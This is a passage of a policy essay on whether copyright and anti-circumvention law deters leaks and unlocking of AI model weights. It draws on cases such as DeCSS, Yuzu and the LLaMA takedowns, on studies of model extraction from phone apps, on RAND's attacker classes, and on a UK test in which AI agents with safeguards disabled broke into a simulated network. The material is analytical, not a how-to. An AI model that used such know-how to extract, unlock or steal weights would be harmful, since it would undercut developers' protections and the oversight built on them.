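A licensee who gives away unlocked weights almost certainly commits no crime under section 1201, because section 1204 applies only to someone who acts wilfully and "for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". A licensee who sold them would risk up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both maximums double for a later offence. However, copyright law defines financial gain to include receiving anything of value, so swapping the weights for other leaked files might count. And if copyright protects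 the weights, distributing copies worth more than $1,000 can be criminal infringement even without a profit motive.

An injunction is more useful before a leak than after one. It can forbid the licensee to post the file again, but it doesn't bind strangers who already have a copy.

### DeCSS in New York and Oslo

DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, appeared online in October 1999. Its best-known author was Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian. His two co-authors stayed anonymous.

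In the United States, the film studios sued people who had put the program on their websites. The main defendant was Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine and was easy to find. The studios won an injunction that barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and the Second Circuit upheld it in 2001.

Norway had no equivalent of section 1201 at the time, so prosecutors charged Johansen under a general law against breaking into protected data. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December. The courts held that he was entitled to access the films on DVDs he had bought. Prosecutors could identify and reach Johansen, but the law they had didn't cover what he did.

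Neither case affected the supply of DeCSS much. Copies had spread to hundreds of websites before the New York court ruled, and programmers later wrote other free software that does the same job.

### An arrest in Las Vegas

Elcomsoft, whose e-book program led to Judge Whyte's ruling on public-domain works, was based in Moscow. American prosecutors could reach the company mainly because Dmitry Sklyarov, the employee who had written much of the program, flew to Las Vegas in July 2001 to speak at a hacker conference, and the FBI arrested him there.

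Adobe, which had made the original complaint, withdrew its support for the prosecution within days, after protests. In December 2001 the government agreed to drop the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony, and he went home. The government continued its case against Elcomsoft, but a jury acquitted the company of every charge a year later. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the program was illegal but didn't believe the company had meant to break the law.

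The verdict shows that having to prove a defendant acted "wilfully" can make a criminal conviction hard to win. Elcomsoft had sold the program openly, for money, and prosecutors still couldn't persuade a jury. The company had stopped selling the program before the arrest because Adobe complained, though buyers kept their copies. The complaint therefore achieved most of what the prosecution could have, against a business with a reputation and customers to protect.

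### Nintendo's modders and emulators

Nintendo has enforced its locks more persistently than almost any other company. Its biggest success was against Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for running pirated games on the Switch console. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic; Max Louarn, who was French; and Yuanning Chen, who lived in China.

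Only Bowser had reached an American courtroom by February 2022, when a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle its civil suit. Bowser handled publicity and customers, and was not the one who had defeated the console's security. Team Xecuter's products largely disappeared, but Atmosphère, a free, independently written program that lets people run unapproved software on a Switch, stayed online.

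Yuzu, an emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on an ordinary computer, is the closer parallel to locked weights. The games were encrypted and Yuzu didn't come with the keys, so users had to supply real ones taken from a console. Nintendo sued the developers' company, Tropic Haze, in Rhode Island in February 2024, arguing that decrypting games this way was circumvention. An outsider who opens leaked weights with a real key and independent software would be doing much the same thing.

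Within about a week of Nintendo's lawsuit, Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop work and hand over its website, so the court never decided a contested case. The company was registered in the United States and took donations, so Nintendo could find it and had leverage over it.

Yuzu's code was open source, and other programmers soon released versions of it under new names. That May, GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, removed more than 8,500 copies after another notice from Nintendo, but copies survived elsewhere. The lawsuit ended the original team's work, which matters because an emulator may need fixes for each new game. Model weights don't need that kind of maintenance, so a leaked copy will work as well in five years as it does on the first day.

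### The notices over LLaMA

The best-documented leak of model weights involved Meta's first LLaMA models. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered them to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole package about a week later on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

This leak closely resembled the example of the 1,000 licensees, except that the weights had no lock. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* reported that the person who posted them used the name "llamanon". The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so no single company could delete it. Somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page "to distribute more efficiently". No lawsuit against the leaker is publicly known.

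Meta targeted the websites instead. In a notice to GitHub dated March 20, 2023, Meta (2023) alleged copyright infringement by llama-dl, a project that helped people download the models. Meta didn't mention circumvention, which wouldn't have applied because the files had no lock. OpSec Online, the contractor that sent the notice, had reviewed only some of the copies that other users had made of the project, but believed that all or most of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network.

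That is a fast result for a claim that might have failed in court. GitHub didn't have to decide whether copyright protected LLaMA. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that a host isn't liable for infringing material its users post if it follows the notice-and-takedown rules. GitHub therefore has a strong reason to comply. The notice was carefully worded, describing Meta as the owner of the copyright "and/or" of exclusive rights. The sender's statement under penalty of perjury was about being authorised to act for the owner.

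A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and the complaining company then generally has to sue within about two weeks to keep the material offline. Suing would be risky for a developer whose weights may have no copyright, because if it lost, everyone would know that its future notices were worthless. Until a counter-notice forces that choice, the developer can use takedowns without a court deciding whether its weights are copyrighted.

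Takedown notices work against people who can be found, or against the companies that host their files. llama-dl's developer published under a real name, and GitHub, which hosted it, is an American company. The notices made LLaMA slightly harder to find but couldn't remove it from BitTorrent, so the weights stayed available.

### Leaks in 2026

The largest recent takedown campaign by an AI company concerned source code. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Diego Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*, reports that the company used takedown notices to remove more than 8,000 copies from GitHub. However, a rewritten version had appeared within hours.

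The Claw-Code project says its rewrite contains none of Anthropic's code and no model weights. According to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, nobody has yet tested in court whether it infringes. Weights would be harder to recreate without copying. A programmer can read source code and write something that does the same job, but no one can read 70 billion numbers and write equivalent ones by hand. The nearest substitute is to train a new model on the old one's answers, which takes much more computing.

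The only recent example involving weights themselves is a legal notice from Meta. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Meta sent the notice to the Heretic project about modified versions of its Llama models, and the project removed them from the repositories it controlled. Those weights weren't locked either. No leak or extraction of locked weights in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to have led to a claim of circumvention.

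### Models taken from phone apps

People have had locked models on their phones for years, inside apps. Apps that recognise faces or read bank cards often run a small model on the phone itself, and some developers encrypt the model file. Researchers have repeatedly measured how many of these models they could extract.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), the first large study, examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In 41% of those, the model had no protection. Where there was some protection, the researchers still extracted the model in 66% of cases (*NeuroDeX*, 2025, also cites these results). If the 66% rate held for every protected app, about 80% of the machine-learning apps would have a model open to extraction ($0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.66$).

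*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, describes a later, larger study that found 16,500 models in more than 200,000 Android apps. Extracting models directly from the app packages worked for 48.81% of all models, and for 33.83% after duplicates were removed. The extracted files are often usable. *NeuroDeX* reports that DeMistify, an automated tool that extracts and reuses app models, ran 82.73% of them.

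The most recent target is Apple. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) catalogues the hundreds of models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as sorting text messages and analysing photos. The researchers worked from Apple's firmware files, an iPhone X and a jailbroken virtual device (one with Apple's restrictions removed). Apple has already used section 1201 in a lawsuit against Corellium, a company that sells virtual iPhones to security researchers, and settled the circumvention claim in 2021.

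No lawsuit, prosecution or takedown over any of these extractions is publicly known, even though academic researchers normally publish under their own names and describe what they did. Some of the app developers may never have heard about the studies, and others may have complained privately. Suing a university over a small face-recognition model would bring bad publicity and little money, and the exception for encryption research might protect some of the work.

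The extraction rates probably overstate the danger to a well-protected language model. Most of the apps used software locks on devices that the researchers controlled, the weakest arrangement a developer could choose, and many of the models were worth little compared with a frontier system. But a developer who ships a valuable model with the key hidden in the program has much the same technical protection as those apps, and more reason to expect an attack.

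## Whether legal threats change what attackers and researchers do

Lawsuits show what happens to people who get caught, but a law can also work by discouraging people who then never appear in any record. The simplest model of deterrence treats breaking a lock as a calculation. A person does it if

$$G > C + pF$$

where $G$ is what they gain from a plain copy of the weights, $C$ is the cost of the attack, $p$ is the chance of punishment and $F$ is the size of the punishment, all in money terms. A better lock raises $C$. The law can only raise $pF$.

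Suppose an unlocked copy of a model's weights is worth $20,000 to a licensee, the attack needed to get it would cost $5,000, and losing a lawsuit would cost $300,000. The licensee would gain $15,000 if the attack went unpunished, so the legal threat deters them if they put their chance of losing a lawsuit above 5%. If the only penalty were $2,500, the maximum statutory damages for one act of circumvention, the threat would fail even if the penalty were certain.

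Real people don't know these numbers, so they act on what they believe about them. Some also leak on principle or to impress their friends, and those motives are hard to quantify. The model is still useful because it shows that a legal threat deters only attackers who expect to get caught and have something to lose.

### How rarely each recipient would have to leak

A developer who fears misuse needs the threat to work on everyone who holds the locked weights. Suppose each of the 1,000 recipients in the earlier example independently has a 0.5% chance of posting a plain copy, five times the rate used there. The chance of at least one leak is

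$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 99\%$$

If the law halved each recipient's chance, the total chance would still be about 92%. To bring the total down to 1%, the law would have to cut each recipient's chance by a factor of 500, from 0.5% to about 0.001%. If each recipient's chance stayed at 0.5%, a developer could reach the same 1% total only by having just two recipients.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people leak locked weights. The calculation also assumes that recipients leak independently of one another, which can't be quite right. If they all have the same lock and somebody publishes a way to break it, many of them become able to leak at once. For a given average leak rate, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak. In the extreme case, where either every recipient leaks or none does, that chance is only 0.5%. But grudges, money troubles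 and carelessness differ from one recipient to the next, so the true chance is probably much closer to the figure that assumes independence.

Halving the individual chance still cuts the expected number of leaks from 5 to 2.5 and delays the first one. If 0.5% is a yearly chance, spread evenly over the year, the average wait for the first leak rises from about 10 weeks to about 21.

### What anti-piracy laws did to copying

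Some of the clearest evidence that a legal threat can reduce copying comes from Sweden, where a law that took effect in April 2009 let copyright holders go to court to learn the identities of suspected file-sharers. In *Piracy and Music Sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, which they attributed to weak enforcement. People seem to have thought punishment was more likely when the law took effect, then changed their minds when they saw little enforcement.

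Two studies from 2014 disagree about the effect of a French law under which repeat file-sharers could lose their internet connection. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared France with other European countries and found that the law raised sales of songs on iTunes by about 22%. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found that the law had not reduced piracy.

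Even the Swedish result would be a poor one for locked weights, because a single remaining leaker can supply everybody with a model, while a record company gains from every person who stops copying. These studies also covered ordinary downloaders, who are more like the strangers who pick up a leaked model than the person who unlocks it. If the weights have no copyright, those strangers have little to fear from American law.

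Research on computer games gives a better idea of what a delay is worth. William Volckmann studied 86 games protected by a lock called Denuvo and released on Steam, an online games shop, between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). Cracking groups took a partly random amount of time to break the lock, and he used that randomness to estimate how much revenue it protected, according to TechSpot. A game cracked in its first week lost about 20% of its total revenue. The loss was about 5% if the crack came after six weeks and close to zero after twelve.

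Volckmann measured the effect of Denuvo, a lock on games, rather than the effect of the law protecting it. Games are copyrighted and the law clearly protects their locks, but cracking groups still broke Denuvo. Publishers can tolerate this because games earn most of their money early. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* quotes his conclusion that publishers could later remove the lock "with minimal losses".

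A company that sells a model for profit may be in a similar position, since newer models soon replace it. A dangerous model is still dangerous after twelve weeks, but freely available models may catch up with it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models trailed the best models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. If they catch up that fast, a ten-week delay covers a fair part of the time in which the lock matters. AISI warned, though, that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

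### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

Police have tested deterrence more directly on "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks. Customers pay for a subscription, starting at a few dollars, to knock somebody's website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic.

In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied the largest campaign against these sites up to that time. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second round took 13 more domains in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered.

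The researchers hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the visitors, and they compared four sets of data on attacks. They found that:

- 25 of the 48 booters came back, typically within a day
- the revived sites had 80–90% less traffic than before
- attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks
- the second round had no clear effect, and every booter in it returned

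The 20–40% figure may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often dip around Christmas. An earlier round of seizures, in December 2018, also had only a brief effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one seized booter was back among the million most popular websites within three days, using a domain that had been registered in June 2018 and left idle until the seizure.

A much cheaper measure may have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booter services that the attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Vu and colleagues note that many users wrongly believe using a booter is legal,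 so they can learn something new from a warning.

The adverts are a useful precedent for a developer with 1,000 known licensees. The developer can warn each licensee that unlocking the model is forbidden and that copies are traceable, and can repeat the warning whenever the program starts. This might well stop a careless employee, but a capable attacker already knows both facts.

The seizures are less relevant to leaked weights, because a leaker only has to upload a file once. A booter needs a website, paying customers and a way to collect money, and police can interfere with all of them for as long as it operates.

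### Which attackers have something to lose

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), divides attackers into five classes by their resources: amateurs (OC1), opportunistic professionals (OC2), criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), leading states in their ordinary operations (OC4), and leading states pursuing their highest priorities (OC5). RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights from an AI company, and estimated how feasible each was for each class. Eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4, OC5 or both.

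These classes measure skill and money, but deterrence also depends on whether anyone can identify the attacker and whether a court can reach them. OC3 contains both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. A gang may be anonymous and abroad, while an employee of a licensee can be identified and has a salary, and probably a reference, to lose. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and among capable attackers, insiders are also the ones a legal threat is most likely to deter.

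The last two columns of the table are judgements based on the evidence in this section and the enforcement record, not RAND's findings. RAND has no separate class for ordinary companies.

| Attacker | Nearest RAND class | Exposure to the law | Likely effect of a legal threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a licence | OC1 or OC2 | Traceable if each copy is marked, but has little money | Discourages some |
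| Insider at a licensee | OC3 | Identifiable, with a job to lose | Discourages many, but not all |
| Company | Varies | Has assets, customers and a reputation | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Criminal group | OC3 | Usually anonymous, often abroad | Small |
| State agency | OC4 or OC5 | Almost none | Close to zero |

The effect of legal threats on hobbyists is the hardest to judge. Most will never try to break a lock, and a lawyer's letter would frighten many of those who do. But the recipients may include hundreds of hobbyists, so even if only a small share ignore the threat, that could still be several people trying to break the lock.

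### States and foreign companies

A state agency has little to fear from a lawsuit, and its attacks may cost less than they seem to. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that already has such a tool can reuse it, so each further attack costs much less. Punishment is also unlikely. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

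In 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, but none is known to have appeared in an American court. *Redline Drawn*, a report by the security company FireEye (2016), found that intrusions by 72 suspected China-based groups declined from mid-2014. The timing fits the indictment, but FireEye also pointed to reforms in the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers and wider pressure from the US government, so the decline can't show that criminal charges deter states.

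Charges are a more serious threat to someone prosecutors can reach. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, an insider in RAND's terms, for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Foreign companies are a harder case because they have brands and customers to protect. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that when an American provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. Anthropic had already reported, according to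 Just Security, that three of the six used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the agencies' allegations an attack on China's AI development.

The episode bears on whether foreign companies will obey an American developer's terms, even though distillation does not involve breaking a lock. If the allegations are true, the terms and the account bans did not stop these six companies. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which suggests that the companies had little to fear at home, though not that Beijing ordered the campaigns. The agencies recommended mostly technical remedies, including better detection and quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

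Unauthorised distillation is also hard to detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press (2026) that separating it from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He also doubted that President Trump would want to upset Beijing over the issue before a planned visit. A developer hoping that Washington will punish a foreign company for using directly copied weights would depend on the same politics.

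Distillation also limits what a tougher law against lock-breaking could achieve, since a company that finds breaking locks too risky can instead send the model more questions and train its own model on the answers. But Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. If so, a foreign company would still have some reason to want the real weights.

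### Cheaper attacks

AI agents are making attacks cheaper, which weakens deterrence even if the law stays the same. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

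AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Breaking into a network is also different from defeating a hardware lock. But an outsider who wants locked weights can attack a licensee that holds them, and at least one of 1,000 licensees probably has a less secure network than the one in the test.

Costs have fallen for beginners too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of hacking exercises that people had mostly struggled with, even with AI help. When RAND gave an AI agent the same exercises with simple instructions, the agent solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

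Suppose an attacker would gain $20,000 from the weights and lose $300,000 in a lawsuit. If the attack costs $50,000, the lock is enough to deter it without the law. If an agent cuts the cost to $500, the lock hardly matters, and the attacker will go ahead unless the chance of losing a lawsuit is above 6.5%. That threshold is hard to reach when the attacker may be anonymous or abroad.

Hosted agents could have the opposite effect, because their users leave records with the company that runs the agent, and investigators might obtain them. An agent built on an open-weight model and run at home leaves no such records.

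### Keeping plain copies out of legitimate business

The strongest argument for the law is that it can deter companies from using a model that has already leaked. A bank that used a leaked copy would have to hide it from its auditors, insurers and staff, any of whom might report it. The chance of discovery is high, and the bank has a lot to lose and can buy a licence instead. Few respectable companies would take that risk, at least in countries where the developer can sue.

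The LLaMA leak provides a small piece of evidence that legal claims affect what researchers do. In 2023 a team of university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna. By then anyone could get Meta's weights through BitTorrent, but the team at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, and said this was to comply with Meta's licence. The copyright behind that licence was as doubtful then as it is now. People who publish under their own names often obey a legal claim that might fail in court, because they don't want to be the test case.

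The law can also push sellers of unlocking tools off mainstream platforms. Vu and colleagues describe a similar effect on booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, their revenue fell sharply, and they turned to cryptocurrency. Between April and August 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests, and booters have almost vanished from search results. Some operators gave up. The day after the first seizures, one wrote that the income was risky and more police action was coming.

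A service that unlocks models for a fee would have the same weak points, particularly if it needed an update for every new lock. Legal threats that drove it onto obscure forums would keep away customers who lack the skill or patience to find it. The threats would have little effect on capable attackers, who don't need to buy the service.

Legal threats might give a developer that sells licences most of the protection it needs, but they give much less to a developer worried about weapons, because the people it fears have no auditors.

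This kind of deterrence also depends partly on legal uncertainty. If an American court ruled that weights have no copyright, a company that had downloaded a leaked copy in good faith would have much less reason to avoid using it.

### Researchers

Good-faith researchers are easier to deter than almost anyone else discussed in this section. They publish under their own names, so they are easy to find, and they usually gain no more than a paper. Even a small legal risk can put them off.

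Researchers who study locks on films and music have complained about the American anti-circumvention law for years. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) notes that piracy continued after the law took effect, while it restricted security researchers who wanted to analyse the locks. Exemptions granted in 2018 gave these researchers more freedom.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes similar caution among people who test AI systems. Some wait for others to go first, share sensitive findings only with close contacts, or choose less risky problems to study. The evidence comes from the paper's 23 authors, who also drew on informal discussions with colleagues and call their sample imperfect. The sample could understate the problem because it leaves out people whom the legal risk deterred from testing, or overstate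 it because the authors were campaigning for more protection.

More than 350 researchers and professionals signed an open letter making the same complaint. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) presented the letter to the Copyright Office as proof of a broad chilling effect. The letter shows that many people were worried, but not how many studies they abandoned or whether section 1201 was the reason.

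The usual reply is that contract terms and account bans discourage researchers more than anti-circumvention law does. The Register of Copyrights concluded roughly the same, and much of the researchers' own evidence supports it. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing pictures. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company made it difficult to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

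Midjourney's terms also warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The researchers cited this to the Copyright Office as an example of legal risk, but the threat concerns infringement and doesn't mention locks. Longpre and colleagues accept that protection from lawsuits doesn't stop account bans, so they ask companies for separate promises not to sue and not to ban.

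Locked weights would change what researchers risk, because they would have to break real encryption and might have no account to lose. If the package contains copyrighted work, section 1201 would probably discourage research on locked models more than it has on hosted services. But the researchers who extracted models from phone apps still published their results, so not everyone is deterred.

A developer that owns the protected work could remove much of that fear by giving researchers permission in the licence. Longpre and colleagues drafted a promise that a company would make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. OpenAI extended its own protection to research on model safety after reading an early draft. The promise protects researchers less if the company alone decides what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic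 did in their 2024 policies. It should weaken deterrence only slightly, because it would not cover a person who posts the unlocked weights online.
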